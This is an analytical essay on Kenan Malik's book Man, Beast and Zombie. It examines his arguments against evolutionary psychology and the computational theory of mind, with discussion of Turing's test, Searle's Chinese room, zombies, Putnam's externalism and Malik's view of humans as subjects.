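# Kenan Malik's Man, Beast and Zombie on machine minds and human nature

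## The book's background and its case against evolutionary psychology

*Man, Beast and Zombie* is a book by Kenan Malik, a British writer and broadcaster who trained in neurobiology and later in the history of science, and worked as a research psychologist in between. Weidenfeld and Nicolson published the 470-page book in London in 2000, with the subtitle *What Science Can and Cannot Tell Us About Human Nature*, and Rutgers University Press published an American edition in 2002. On his website, Malik describes it as both a history of attempts to explain human nature scientifically and a critical appraisal of the sciences that now attempt it. He asks what it is to be human and how much of the answer natural science can supply. The title refers to two answers he rejects, that humans are just animals and that they are zombies, beings that look and behave like normal humans but are not conscious.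 He traces both to what he calls mechanism, the view that natural science is enough to explain mind and society as well as nature.

The "beast" half of the argument concerns evolutionary psychology, the theory that natural selection shaped the mind as a set of mechanisms suited to the lives of our Stone Age ancestors. Malik approaches the theory through its history because he thinks political events did as much as discoveries to make the theory believable.

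### From Unesco Man to evolutionary psychology

The history centres on the aftermath of Nazism. In 1950 Unesco, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, declared that race was less a biological phenomenon than "a social myth". Raymond Tallis retells the story in *Against Dr Panglum* (2001), a review for the magazine Prospect. In his account, Unesco drew heavily on the anthropologist Franz Boas and held that the human mind was infinitely plastic, with culture the main source of differences between people. Malik calls this infinitely plastic human Unesco Man. The idea took hold because the death camps had discredited racial science, not because of any new finding. Many scientists felt uneasy when Unesco cited the authority of science for universal brotherhood, an ideal that the evidence supported no better than it supported racial superiority. In *Stone Age Politics*,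 a radio talk of 2001 that he published in 2013, Malik adds that the plastic mind suited an age of social planning, because governments that believed upbringing makes people good or bad could hope to make them good.

Evolutionary biologists were meanwhile rebuilding their theory around the gene. In the gene-centred view, natural selection favours genes that build bodies good at passing them on. This explains why an animal may sacrifice itself for relatives who carry copies of the same genes. Anthony Campbell, in his review *Man, Beast and Zombie* (2000), reports that Malik nicknames four founders of this approach (George Williams, William Hamilton, Robert Trivers and John Maynard Smith) the "Fab Four" and sets against them a "Furious Five" of critics that included Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin.

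The quarrel became public when E. O. Wilson, a Harvard specialist in ants, published *Sociobiology* in 1975. Sociobiology explains social behaviour, including that of humans, by its effect on reproductive success. Some of Wilson's colleagues wrote to the New York Review of Books, accusing him of promoting ideas that had led to the gas chambers. Malik does not repeat the accusation. In *Losing both soul and self* (2000), a Spectator review that is otherwise severely critical of the book, Hugh Lawson-Tancred praises Malik for being so explicit that evolutionary psychology has no connection with racial science.

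Evolutionary psychology also grew out of a revolt within psychology. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner had reduced learning to links between stimuli and responses. Noam Chomsky objected that children master the rules of grammar far too quickly for such training to explain, and cognitive psychologists concluded that the mind has innate structure. Many of them thought that part of the mind was a collection of modules, mental mechanisms each specialised for one kind of task, and that thinking was a kind of computation. Most confined the modules to language and perception. Evolutionary psychologists, led by Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, extended them to almost all thought and added that natural selection had designed each one. Cosmides and Tooby's list includes modules for face recognition, fear, tool use, child care and friendship.

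### What Malik accepts, and the charge of circularity

Campbell reports that Malik thinks the gene-centred theory is broadly right but fails when applied to human affairs. Malik had made this argument more fully two years before the book, in *The Darwinian fallacy* (1998), an essay for Prospect. He agrees with evolutionary psychologists that the newborn mind is not a blank slate. An infant with an empty head would not know which stimuli to attend to, and experiments show that infants already distinguish living things from inanimate objects and prefer human faces. But he thinks the claim that natural selection designed most human behaviour and social structures to spread genes is largely wrong. He also dismisses as "specious nonsense" the idea that modern troubles arise because Stone Age brains have to live in a modern world. He argues that humans made that world, and that it would be odd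 for a brain to be wired to invent modernity but not to cope with it.

That reply is weaker than it looks, since people also invented cigarettes and slot machines, and many cope badly with them. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), who defend an evolutionary approach, offer better evidence against crude mismatch stories in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?* They reject the popular claim that people grow fat because their ancestors, short of sugar and fat, never evolved a way to limit how much of them they ate. They point out that humans do have mechanisms that regulate sugar intake, and that obesity in the West mainly afflicts the poor, especially poor women.

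Keith Harris, in his review *Man, Beast, and Zombie* (2003), quotes a passage from page 195 in which Malik calls sociobiology misguided but grants it "one priceless advantage" because its claims concerned contemporary behaviour. Evolutionary psychologists claim instead that the mechanisms behind behaviour raised fitness fifty or a hundred thousand years ago. If a sociobiologist says that a habit increases the number of surviving offspring, researchers can count the offspring, and a low count is evidence against the theory. An evolutionary psychologist can answer that the habit increased the number in the Stone Age but no longer does, and counting offspring today can't test that claim. Pinker, who has chosen not to have children, calls himself "a horrible mistake" by Darwinian standards. His choice would be evidence against a theory about reproductive success today, but not against one about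 ancestral success.

Malik also doubts that the mind looks modular. In the 1998 essay he uses an example from the archaeologist Steven Mithen, a child who treats a doll as a living person. If one module handles animate things and another handles inanimate ones, the child is ignoring the division between them. Pinker answers that flexibility comes from many competing instincts, but Malik thinks this fails to explain how people combine the outputs of all the modules into one view of the world. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The moon looks bigger near the horizon, even to people who know that it is not. Since they don't believe what their visual module presents, something other than that module must be weighing its output against what they know of astronomy. Fodor's point is compatible with many modules, provided that something non-modular sits above them. It does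 touch a weak spot, though, since Nettle and Scott-Phillips concede that Cosmides and Tooby's school has put less work into how the specialised mechanisms fit together than into finding new ones.

The book's most serious charge is that evolutionary psychologists assume what they say they have found. *Agonising nature of humans* (2001), the geneticist Gabriel Dover's review for Times Higher Education, quotes the key passage, in which Malik presents their assumptions as a parody of a proof. If a mental capacity has specific content, it must be biological; if it is biological, it must have evolved; if it evolved, it must be modular; and since it is modular, it must be innate and evolved. Someone who reasons like this will find innate, evolved modules whatever the data, which is why Malik describes the result as "imposed a priori" rather than discovered. The 1998 essay gives an example of this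 circular reasoning. Cosmides and Tooby have no record of Stone Age minds. According to Malik, they start from what modern people do, know and need, attribute it to the ancient mind, and then use the ancient module to explain the modern behaviour.

The charge is sound against an explanation that stops there, but it has less force against researchers who go on to predict something nobody has yet observed. Nettle and Scott-Phillips describe the modular assumption as a gambit. Biologists already had separate theories of mating, of foraging under threat from predators and of cooperation between unrelated animals, and Cosmides and Tooby guessed that a set of mental mechanisms would correspond to each. The theory of cooperation, for instance, led them to look for a mechanism that detects cheats. If such guesses yielded no new insights, researchers could revise them. The shared assumptions also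 do not dictate every answer, since evolutionary psychologists disagree about why people's performance on reasoning tasks changes with the way the task is presented. But both sides assume evolved specialisation, which Malik wants someone to demonstrate.

Dover already opposed evolutionary psychology and admits his bias. He calls the arguments for it truisms at best and vacuous at worst. He adds an argument from his own field: every person carries a new combination of genes, which interact with one another and with the environment in ways that no general rule can predict. This is true of individuals, but evolutionary psychologists mostly try to explain what people have in common, and Dover grants that a fertilised human egg will on average develop into a human.

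### Hunter-gatherers, apes and genocide

Malik writes in the 1998 essay that behaviour does not fossilise. The archaeological record of how people lived and thought 50,000 years ago is thin, and Malik distrusts the two substitutes for it, studies of living hunter-gatherers and of other animals.

The !Kung San, who live in the border country between Namibia and Botswana, are the hunter-gatherers theorists have most often treated as a model of Stone Age life. Campbell and Lawson-Tancred both report that Malik rejects inferences of this kind in the book, but the example given here comes from the 1998 essay. Wilson had observed that foraging !Kung share many tasks and do not impose sex roles on their children, while the roles are more rigid among !Kung who have settled to farm. Malik says the natural reading is that social development produces the difference. Wilson instead called it hypertrophy,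 as when a baby elephant's teeth lengthen into tusks, and so treated a social change as the outgrowth of a biological one. Malik objects that hypertrophy is the growth of a bodily organ within one lifetime and has no bearing on how societies change. Tallis adds that the !Kung have had as many thousands of years to change as anyone else, and that they may have taken up hunting and gathering only after Bantu herders pushed them off the grazing land.

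Malik is less convincing about knowledge of nature. The anthropologist Scott Atran found that peoples across the world sort plants and animals into groups much like those of scientific biology, and evolutionary psychologists infer an innate "intuitive biology". Malik answers that an average Englishman on a desert island would sort the local species badly, so the skill must come from culture. But the Englishman could not speak !Kung either, and Malik accepts that the capacity for language is innate. An innate capacity to learn something still needs the right experience. Malik is more persuasive when he argues that people everywhere face the same real differences between species and can reason about them, so they may arrive at similar groupings without a special mental module.

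Comparisons with animals can mislead because observers describe animal behaviour in human terms, such as "war" among chimpanzees or "rape" among orang-utans. Malik cites Maynard Smith's remark that this does little harm as long as the observers are interested only in animals. The harm begins when they use what they have called war or rape in animals to explain war or rape in humans.

Malik's main example in the book is genocide. The American scientist Jared Diamond had written that genocide is the hallmark of humanity that has "derived most straightforwardly from animal precursors". In the prologue to *The rise and fall of the third chimpanzee* (1991), Diamond lists genocide among the attributes unique to humans, but he reasons that such attributes must have precursors in other species because they arose so recently and from so small a genetic change. He traces genocide to the contests between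 individuals and between groups that many species sometimes settle by killing, and thinks humans have merely added better weapons.

According to Campbell, Malik answers that the claim holds only if one uses "genocide" so loosely that it means almost nothing. The usual definition requires an intent to destroy a people as such, and a band of chimpanzees that kills a neighbour has no concept of a people, let alone a plan to destroy one. Diamond could reply that a precursor of genocide need not be genocide, just as the precursors of language are not languages. That would justify the word "precursors" but not "most straightforwardly". If genocide requires intent, it differs very greatly from a border killing, and technology explains little of the difference. The rest has to come from ideas about who belongs to which people, and from a state or a movement that acts on them.

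According to Tallis, Malik also observes that genocide horrifies people because it is abnormal. This counts against the view that the worst human acts reveal true human nature. It is not evidence about where the capacity for genocide came from, because a rare behaviour can have ancient origins. Diamond denies that such origins make violence inevitable. He notes that even with two world wars, a smaller share of people died by violence in twentieth-century industrial states than in tribal societies.

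Lawson-Tancred thinks Malik dismisses good evidence. He argues that how much the archaeological record can reveal is an empirical question, and that if scientists can learn that dinosaurs hunted in packs, they may learn a good deal about early humans. Hunter-gatherers may have changed since the Stone Age, but whatever they still share with people in radically different societies is suggestive. Other primates lack reason and language, but he does not think this justifies excluding them. If chimpanzees and humans both practise tribal violence, studying chimpanzees may help people control it, even though part of the human case will remain unexplained.

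Malik's essays offer material for an answer. Shared traits need not show shared instincts, as the case of plants and animals suggests. *Blank Slates and Straw Dogs* (2002), his review of books by Pinker and John Gray, separates two meanings of "human nature", which can be what humans typically do or what natural selection has made them do. The two coincide in dogs, bats and sharks but not in humans, because history also shapes what people typically do. People regarded slavery as natural for most of recorded history, and the revulsion against it is about two centuries old. A resemblance between people and chimpanzees is therefore not enough to show a common cause.

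This is a good reason to treat primate evidence cautiously, but not to ignore it. Malik grants in the 1998 essay that emotions are evolved traits and that humans share many of them with their evolutionary relatives. If humans and chimpanzees inherited anger from a common ancestor, then chimpanzee anger is evidence about human anger, and Lawson-Tancred's modest claim holds. Malik is more convincing when he denies that one explanation can cover playground bullying, tribal conflict and world war.

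### The dispute over method since 2019

The philosopher Subrena Smith has since made a more exact version of Malik's complaint that evolutionary psychologists make claims about an unknowable past. In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019), she argues that the field has no means to solve what she calls the "matching problem". To explain a present-day mental mechanism by natural selection in the Stone Age, researchers must identify the ancestral mechanism it corresponds to, show that it has the function for which that ancestral mechanism was selected, and show that it has this function because it descends from that mechanism. Similarity is not enough, because similar experiences could produce similar brain structures anew in each generation.

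Researchers also cannot infer the ancient mechanisms from the problems that ancestors faced. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (2020), a summary for the website ProSocial World, Smith points out that "predator evasion" can count as one problem or as several smaller ones, and each way of counting implies a different number of mechanisms. She also finds circular reasoning similar to what Malik described, in which researchers identify mechanisms by the behaviour they produce and then sort behaviour by the mechanisms that supposedly cause it.

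In *Is evolutionary psychology impossible*, a reply on the same site, the anthropologist Edward Hagen accepts most of Smith's premises but uses one of her own examples against her. Smith accepts that the blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because all mammals have it, as do birds. Hagen argues that comparison between species can therefore solve the matching problem, and that evolutionary psychologists already use it to study spatial memory, maternal care and the avoidance of infection. The biologist Jerry Coyne makes a related point in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020), on his blog Why Evolution Is True. He writes that nobody could show that the exact neural pathways are the same as those of human ancestors, but that comparisons with other primates and successful predictions can steadily raise confidence in a hypothesis. Smith had anticipated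 part of this argument, and answers that no living species is close enough to humans and that the behaviours in question vary too much between species.

Hagen concedes that the comparative method fails for traits unique to humans, such as language. For language he relies instead on genetic evidence, which he calls "suggestive at best" at present, and on the general principle that scientists may accept the best available explanation without direct proof of every part. This is a large concession, because Malik bases the difference between humans and other animals on language.

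Nettle and Scott-Phillips challenge the premise that Malik and Smith share. They argue that evolutionary psychologists mainly want to know how mental mechanisms work now, rather than to make claims about the past, and use a mechanism's likely function as a guide to its design. This requires them to assume little about ancestral life beyond the existence of solid objects, two sexes, threats and allies. If so, the objection on page 195 is much weaker, because evolutionary psychologists use the Stone Age as a source of hypotheses and test them on living people.

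The objection keeps some of its force. Nettle and Scott-Phillips include among the school's commitments the claim that genes directly specify a core set of specialised mechanisms, and tests on living adults cannot establish that on their own. The standard cautionary example is reading, a complex and useful skill. Hagen himself remarks that if everyone could read and nobody remembered a time before writing, evolutionary psychologists might take it for an adaptation.

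Nettle and Scott-Phillips would rather drop the division between evolutionary and other psychology. They count any psychology that assigns functions to mental mechanisms as evolutionary, which includes nearly all psychology, including Cecilia Heyes's theory that children learn to understand other minds through teaching and culture. Malik, who wrote in 1998 that humans "certainly have an evolved psychology", would probably count too. The remaining dispute is over how many specialised mechanisms people inherit and how many they build as they grow up.

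Some critics think even this settlement is too generous. In *How Deep Do We Have to Go to Rehabilitate Evolutionary Psychology?*, Moore, Witherington and colleagues (2022) argue that taking psychological development seriously is incompatible with evolutionary psychology's core tenets, that selection designed the mind and that the mind computes. *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* (2024) extends discussion of Smith's problem to theories that explain mental disorders as failures of naturally selected mechanisms, or as mismatches between those mechanisms and the modern environment.

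## The book's case against the mind as a computer

The "zombie" half of the book concerns the idea that the mind works like a computer. Evolutionary psychologists took this idea from cognitive science. Campbell reports that Malik reaches it in the concluding chapters, where he discusses artificial intelligence and the old problem of how the mind relates to the body.

### Symbols, Turing's game and Searle's room

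According to the computational theory of mind, thinking is the processing of symbols by rules. A symbol has both a form, such as a shape on paper or a pattern of voltages, and a meaning, but a computer responds only to the form. Suppose a program has a rule to write "Q" whenever it is given "P or Q" and "not P". If someone types in "it is raining or it is snowing" and "it is not raining", the program will print "it is snowing" without understanding what weather is. The rule never leads from true sentences to a false one, so the program reaches the same conclusion as a careful reasoner would.

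The computational theory of mind was attractive because it explained how a purely physical thing could behave rationally. Jerry Fodor, from whom Malik borrowed the example of the moon illusion, argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that the brain computes with sentences in an innate inner code. If thinking is computation, neurons are only one material that can do it, and a computer with the right program would think too.

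The English mathematician Alan Turing had already proposed a way to judge whether a machine thinks. He opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" but immediately replaced it because he expected endless argument over the word "thinking". As Utopia or Dystopia's *Turing and the Chinese Room 2* (2012) recounts, he began with an imitation game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* describes the simpler, better-known version, in which the interrogator questions one hidden respondent and decides whether it is a computer or a human. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an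 average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

Turing offered the imitation game as a criterion of thinking, not a definition. A machine might think and still lose, just as a man pretending to be a computer would be given away by his slow arithmetic. Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, stresses how playful Turing's paper is and regrets that the game was later treated as a serious benchmark.

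Turing also answered nine objections, one of which anticipates Malik's worry about zombies. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks, and that people follow the polite convention that everyone does. Prospect's *The AI delusion* traces the same reasoning to the old puzzle of whether other people might be automata that only simulate consciousness. A zombie would pass Turing's test by definition. His reply shows that an observer could not tell a zombie from a person, but the two could still differ.

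The American philosopher John Searle tried to describe such a case from the inside. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, shut in a room with a book of instructions. New Statesman (2024) retells the story: a note in Chinese comes under the door, he consults the manual, copies out the characters it prescribes and passes them back. The people outside believe they are corresponding with someone who understands Chinese. Yet he understands none of it, and he has done everything that a computer does when it runs a program. Searle's target was what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer would thereby have a mind. He had no objection to computers as tools for studying the mind. He later set out the argument in steps:

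1. Programs are purely syntactic. They specify how to manipulate symbols according to their form.
2. Minds have semantics. Thoughts mean something.
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the Chinese room is meant to support the third. Times Higher Education's *Output* (2003) explains the reasoning: people find a computer's inputs and outputs meaningful, so they treat the steps between them as meaningful too, but the meaning is theirs, not the machine's.

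Defenders of AI could not agree on what was wrong with this argument. Paul Churchland, reviewing Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* in the London Review of Books, noted their "embarrassing lack of unanimity". According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, manual and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the manual and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. According to the robot reply, the program lacks contact with the world, and would understand if it controlled a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle answered that the camera would only send the man more symbols, and that anyone who makes this reply concedes that symbol manipulation is not enough for understanding.

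In answering the systems reply, Searle assumes that the man would know if something inside him understood Chinese. This is not obvious, since a program running in his memory might have beliefs that he lacks. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, a persistent opponent of Searle, complained in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that the story persuades people by discouraging them from imagining how vast and complex the program would have to be. These replies show that the man's ignorance is weak evidence against the room understanding Chinese, though they do not show that the room does understand it.

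Malik's view of either thought experiment in 2000 is less clear. Dover, in Times Higher Education, describes his disagreement with both Searle and Dennett, but neither Dover nor Campbell records a verdict on Turing's test or the Chinese room. In essays over the next few years, Malik instead attacks the computer model for neglecting consciousness and agency. He does argue in Searle's terms in a 2022 newspaper column, *Mimic, Bullshitter and Machine*, where he writes that a program lays down rules for transforming symbols but not what the symbols mean. But while Searle thought that minds depend on the biological powers of brains, Malik writes in the column that meaning comes from living among other people, "embodied and embedded in the world".

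Lawson-Tancred saw no threat to humanism in this research. He thought that thinking machines had shown "just how cheap rationality is", since any sufficiently complex structure can perform simple deduction. He believed that humans were unique in their ability to recognise patterns, which computers could not yet do. Computers can now recognise patterns, so anyone who wants to defend human uniqueness has to rely on something like Malik's claims about meaning and consciousness.

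### Consciousness as an illusion, or set aside

Philosophers usually specify that a zombie has the same physical make-up and behaviour as a conscious person. David Chalmers argued in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that if such a being is even possible, consciousness must be something beyond the physical facts. Dennett thinks the idea is incoherent, because a being that did everything a conscious person does would be conscious. Malik doesn't need to settle this dispute, since his complaint is that scientists describe real people as though they were zombies. In his essay for New Humanist, he distinguishes two ways they do this.

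Some scientists and philosophers call human agency an illusion. The neuroscientist Colin Blakemore wrote that machinery in the brain produces people's feeling of being in control of their actions, and that natural selection designed this machinery because it was useful. Paul and Patricia Churchland go further and argue that beliefs and desires do not exist. They regard both as part of a "folk psychology" that a mature science of the brain will replace. Malik jokes that the Churchlands cannot believe their own theory if beliefs do not exist.

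The joke does not show that the Churchlands contradict themselves by putting forward their theory. Paul Churchland had answered it in 1981 with a parody. Someone who thinks that a vital spirit keeps people alive might say that anyone who denies this must be dead, and therefore cannot be saying anything. This reply assumes the theory in dispute, and so does the joke. The Churchlands can say that a better science will describe whatever happens in their heads when they put forward a theory as something other than a belief. They still have to explain what that is.

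Malik developed a more serious version in a 2006 essay, which Danijela Mažar translated into Croatian as *Što nam znanost može, a što ne može reći o ljudskoj prirodi*. Natural selection favours beliefs that help an organism survive and reproduce, and these are not always true. Evolution often produces accurate beliefs, because a zebra that thinks lions are friendly is unlikely to live long. But if Blakemore is right, it has also produced the useful but false belief that people control their actions. Malik asks how anyone could tell which evolved dispositions lead to truth if human reasoning is nothing but a set of them. The question also applies to Blakemore's own theory, which is a product of that reasoning. Malik quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that nobody can accept an evolutionary explanation of reason without first trusting reason on other grounds.

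Nagel's point is sound, but it weakens Blakemore's position less than Malik suggests. Natural selection could have given people reliable eyesight and a poor sense of why they act, and researchers could use their eyesight to find this out. People learned in a similar way, by measuring the moon, that it does not grow near the horizon. Someone who thinks that one human conviction is an illusion can still trust the rest. Malik's own argument is also circular, because he relies on reasoning to conclude that human beings can rise above their evolutionary inheritance.

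Steven Pinker says he is as certain that he is sentient as he is of anything, and he thinks sentience explains why disabling a person is murder while disabling a robot is only damage to property. He admits that nobody knows how to explain sentience, but says psychologists can still understand how the mind works. Malik finds it bizarre to treat sentience as central to human thinking and yet irrelevant to a theory of the mind. He repeats Tallis's comparison of this approach to trying to build a house from the second floor up.

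Pinker can reply that he and Malik use the word "sentience" differently. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he separated sentience, the raw feel of experience, from self-knowledge and from the ability to report and reason about information. He thought that computation could explain the last two and left only the first unexplained. In the 2006 essay, Malik takes Pinker's "sentience" to include self-awareness and the capacity to act freely. Pinker's position would be absurd if the word meant that, but it is consistent under his own definition. However, his theory would then be just as true of a zombie. If raw feeling makes no difference to how the mind works, an account of how it works cannot distinguish a person who feels pain from an automaton that winces and takes an aspirin. Pinker could accept this, since he says openly that he has no theory of sentience, but for Malik it means that Pinker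 has left out the subject whose mind he set out to explain.

### Dennett, Searle and the mind in the head

Campbell reports that Malik has a good deal of sympathy with Dennett but does not think Dennett has solved the problem of subjectivity. They are clearly closest on free will. Harris reports that Malik agrees in the book with Dennett that there could be no free will without determinism. Malik returned to the subject in *On Freedom and Free Will* (2003), a review of Dennett's *Freedom Evolves*. Dennett imagines turning his head to avoid a baseball thrown at his face. He argues that the ball was not bound to hit him, even if every event has a cause. The cause that matters is his desire not to be hit, and on another day he might take the blow to help his team. Malik accepts this argument but rejects what Dennett goes on to say about the self.

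Dennett holds that the self is the outcome of the brain's processes and does not govern them. Malik concludes that this reduces free will to "the capacity to know that something is being done in your name", and that Dennett has redefined freedom out of existence. This seems unfair to the baseball example, where the player's desire moves his head and he does not merely learn that it has moved. Malik's objection that Dennett treats agency as simply biological is stronger, because people with much the same brains can do very different things in different societies.

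Malik shares Searle's conviction that a materialist can treat subjective experience as real. According to The New York Review of Books, Searle's larger case against the computer model rests on the claim that every mental phenomenon is at least potentially conscious, which is close to Tallis's point about the house. Searle held that the brain causes consciousness and that consciousness is a higher-level feature of the brain, much as liquidity is a feature of water. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, called this "highly idiosyncratic" because Searle wanted science to include something essentially subjective alongside the objective things it normally studies.

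*The heart between the mind and brain*, which appears without a byline on The Independent's website, reviews another of Searle's books and makes a different criticism, that he treats a description as an explanation. The comparison with water shows why this is fair, because physicists can explain how the behaviour of molecules makes water flow, but nobody can yet explain how the behaviour of neurons produces the feeling of pain.

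According to Dover, Searle locates the mind in the brain's hardware and Dennett in its software, while Malik denies that it is inside the head at all. Malik sees the mind as an "interaction" of biological, social and historical forces rather than a thing with a location.

The contrast oversimplifies at least Dennett's view. Malik's own review quotes Dennett's suggestion that people grow into their own picture of themselves, or into the picture they discover others have of them, so other people help make the self. Dennett still thinks this self is a pattern of activity in a brain. Malik's claim is stronger, and he needs an argument for it.

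### From public language to a public mind

Malik gives the argument in a chapter called "The Extended Mind". Murphy (2016), in *Kenan Malik's Extended Mind*, reduces it to three steps:

1. Language structures the human mind.
2. Language is public.
3. Therefore, the mind itself is public.

The second step draws on the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who helped found the computer model of mind in the 1960s and later turned against it. Putnam came to defend externalism about meaning, the view that what a word means depends partly on the world and on other speakers, not only on what is in the speaker's head. His original example, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), was that he could not tell an elm from a beech. Malik uses elm and ash, and writes that many Westerners have separate ideas of the two trees but could not tell them apart in a wood. Suppose that all a woman knows about either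 is that it is a large tree that loses its leaves in winter. That description fits elms and ashes equally well. Yet when she says that disease has killed the elms, she is talking about elms, and whether she is right does not depend on what happened to the ashes. Her word must therefore refer to elms partly because other people can identify them.

Malik makes the same point about DNA. Most people who use the word have at best a vague picture of a twisted ladder that has something to do with heredity. He says this picture is "insufficient to 'hook on to' DNA as an object in the world", and quotes Putnam's view that the reference is "socially fixed". On his account, even someone who talks about a rose relies on what gardeners, botanists and molecular biologists know.

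These examples support externalism well, but they do not all show that meaning is social. Murphy observes that the scientific nature of DNA determines what the word refers to, even for speakers who know no science. Putnam himself argued that "water" referred to H2O before anyone had heard of hydrogen. The substance itself fixed the reference then, whereas botanists fix the reference of "elm". Murphy replies on Malik's behalf that whatever science fixes is also fixed socially, since science is a social activity. That reply covers "DNA", a word scientists introduced, but not "water" as a Stone Age hunter would have used it.

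Murphy's main objection concerns Malik's description of the opposing theory. Again following Putnam, Malik writes that on the computational theory each person's mind contains "everything that is necessary for the use of language". Murphy answers that this could be true even if the inner machinery were not sufficient for using language. He compares it with DNA, which an organism needs to develop its traits but which does not determine them without an environment. The comparison is good, but it doesn't quite support the quoted claim. If using a language also takes other speakers, then they are necessary too, and not everything necessary is in the individual mind. Murphy can still say that the inner machinery is one necessary part, which both a computational theorist and Malik can accept.

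Murphy also thinks that Malik has misdescribed Fodor. He finds it hard to imagine what a wholly individual language would be, and doubts that Fodor believed in one. Fodor's claim was that nobody can learn a language without already knowing one. To learn what "elm" means, a child has to guess what the word applies to and must frame that guess in some medium. That medium is the innate code, which nobody has to learn, so there is no infinite regress. Putnam objected that on this view people can never acquire a new concept, because every word they learn must already have a translation in the code. But Fodor was offering a theory of what makes learning possible, which is compatible with English being as public as Malik takes it to be.

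Murphy overstates his case when he says Fodor follows Wittgenstein as much as anyone does. Wittgenstein famously argued that a private language is impossible, but Fodor titled a chapter "How There Could Be a Private Language and What It Must Be Like". For a time, Fodor also urged psychologists to study mental processes without regard to what the symbols refer to. So Malik had some reason to call Fodor an individualist.

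But by *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) Fodor had accepted that what a thought is about depends on causal links with the world, while still holding that thinking is computation in the head. He argued that asking a botanist which tree is the elm is much like reading a thermometer, and nobody concludes that a thermometer contains part of its reader's mind. If this position is coherent, Putnam's examples refute only the claim that computation in the head is enough to give thoughts their meaning, not the computational theory itself.

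Malik's step from public language to a public mind has the same problem. His conclusion follows from his two premises only if whatever has a public structure is itself public, and there are many exceptions. A person gets her accent from a community, but the accent is a habit of her own brain and tongue, and she would keep it if she were stranded alone on an island. Something can therefore be formed by society without consisting of social relations. Donald Davidson made a similar point about externalism with the example of sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, so a doctor could not identify it by examining the skin alone, but the burn is still on the skin. Likewise, a thought about elms might depend on elms and botanists for its meaning and still be in the head.

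According to Jonathan Rée's review (reposted to a mailing list in Broderick 2001, *Man, Beast and Zombie, 2 reviews*), Malik says that subjective reasons rest on nothing more mysterious than social relationships that develop through history and language. "Rest on" can mean that reasons arise from these relationships or that they are made of them, and the examples support only the first reading.

The first premise is also too broad. Malik had granted in 1998 that infants tell living things from inanimate objects and prefer human faces. They do this before they can speak, so at least part of the mind has a structure that does not come from language.

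In a 1998 paper with the same title as Malik's chapter, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued more directly that the mind extends beyond the head. They imagined a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in a notebook, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind because it does the job that memory does for other people. Menary (2010), in *The Extended Mind*, distinguishes this "active externalism" from Putnam and Tyler Burge's externalism about meaning. The notebook takes part in the man's thinking as it happens, whereas the botanists who help fix the meaning of "elm" take no part in the woman's thinking when she uses the word. To conclude from Putnam's examples that the mind extends beyond the head, Malik would need an argument more like Clark and Chalmers's, perhaps with conversation in place of the notebook.

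Externalism weakens Searle's case against the computer. Searle dismissed the robot reply because the man in the room would not know that some of his symbols came from a camera. But the woman who talks about elms does not know what connects her word to the trees either, and it still refers to them. If the right connections are enough for reference, a robot connected in the right way to trees and to other speakers might refer to elms too. Malik could answer that reference is not understanding, and that the robot would have no more idea of what an elm is than she does. He would then need to say what understanding adds to reference, which a social account of meaning does not explain.

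It also does not supply consciousness. In a village of zombies with its own gardeners and botanists, the inhabitants would ask one another about trees, defer to the experts and correct each other's mistakes. Putnam's account of reference would not distinguish their word "elm" from ours. The Independent's reviewer suggests that feelings, too, lie partly outside the head, in relations with other people, which is plausible for shame or envy but much less so for toothache.

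## Humans as subjects and objects, and the objections of reviewers

Malik rejects both evolutionary psychology and the computer model of mind because he thinks they treat people only as objects that natural forces act on. He argues that people are also subjects, who think, have purposes and act for reasons. He set out this thesis most briefly in his 2001 essay for New Humanist, which argues that humans are exceptional because nobody can understand them "solely as natural beings".

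### From disenchanted nature to human reasons

Malik's argument begins with the history of science. Before the scientific revolution people saw purposes throughout nature, and a follower of Aristotle would have said that a stone falls because it seeks its natural place. Scientists succeeded by giving up such explanations, a change that Malik calls the disenchantment of nature, after the sociologist Max Weber. He means that scientists treat ants and apes as they treat machines, as things without agency or will, though not that ants work like televisions.

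A scientist who treats nature as mindless still has to think of herself as a mind that observes it. This is easy when she studies rocks or beetles, but when she studies people, she is part of what she studies. Malik quotes the philosopher Kate Soper on humanity's "simultaneous immanence and transcendence", meaning that people are part of nature but stand apart from it whenever they reflect on it.

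This argument proves less than Malik wants. A physiologist who studies digestion also digests, and that does not make her results less reliable. The mind is a harder case because a complete theory of it would have to explain how people invent theories and tell good ones from bad. That is a lot to ask of natural scientists, but the difficulty does not show that they could never do it.

Malik then argues that people pursue goals that do not come from natural selection. A beaver does not ask whether there is a better way to build a dam, and a swallow does not wonder what would happen if it flew further south, but people do ask such questions. They study the structure of DNA and what the sun is made of, though their ancestors' survival did not depend on knowing either. In the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated, chimpanzees have barely changed their way of life, while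 humans have gone from cave art to quantum physics because each generation improves on the work of the last. In his 2006 essay, Malik grants that chimpanzees have culture if the word means knowledge and habits acquired from others, since some of them learn to crack nuts with a stone hammer and anvil, but he thinks the process behind the Industrial Revolution or the idea of human rights was fundamentally different.

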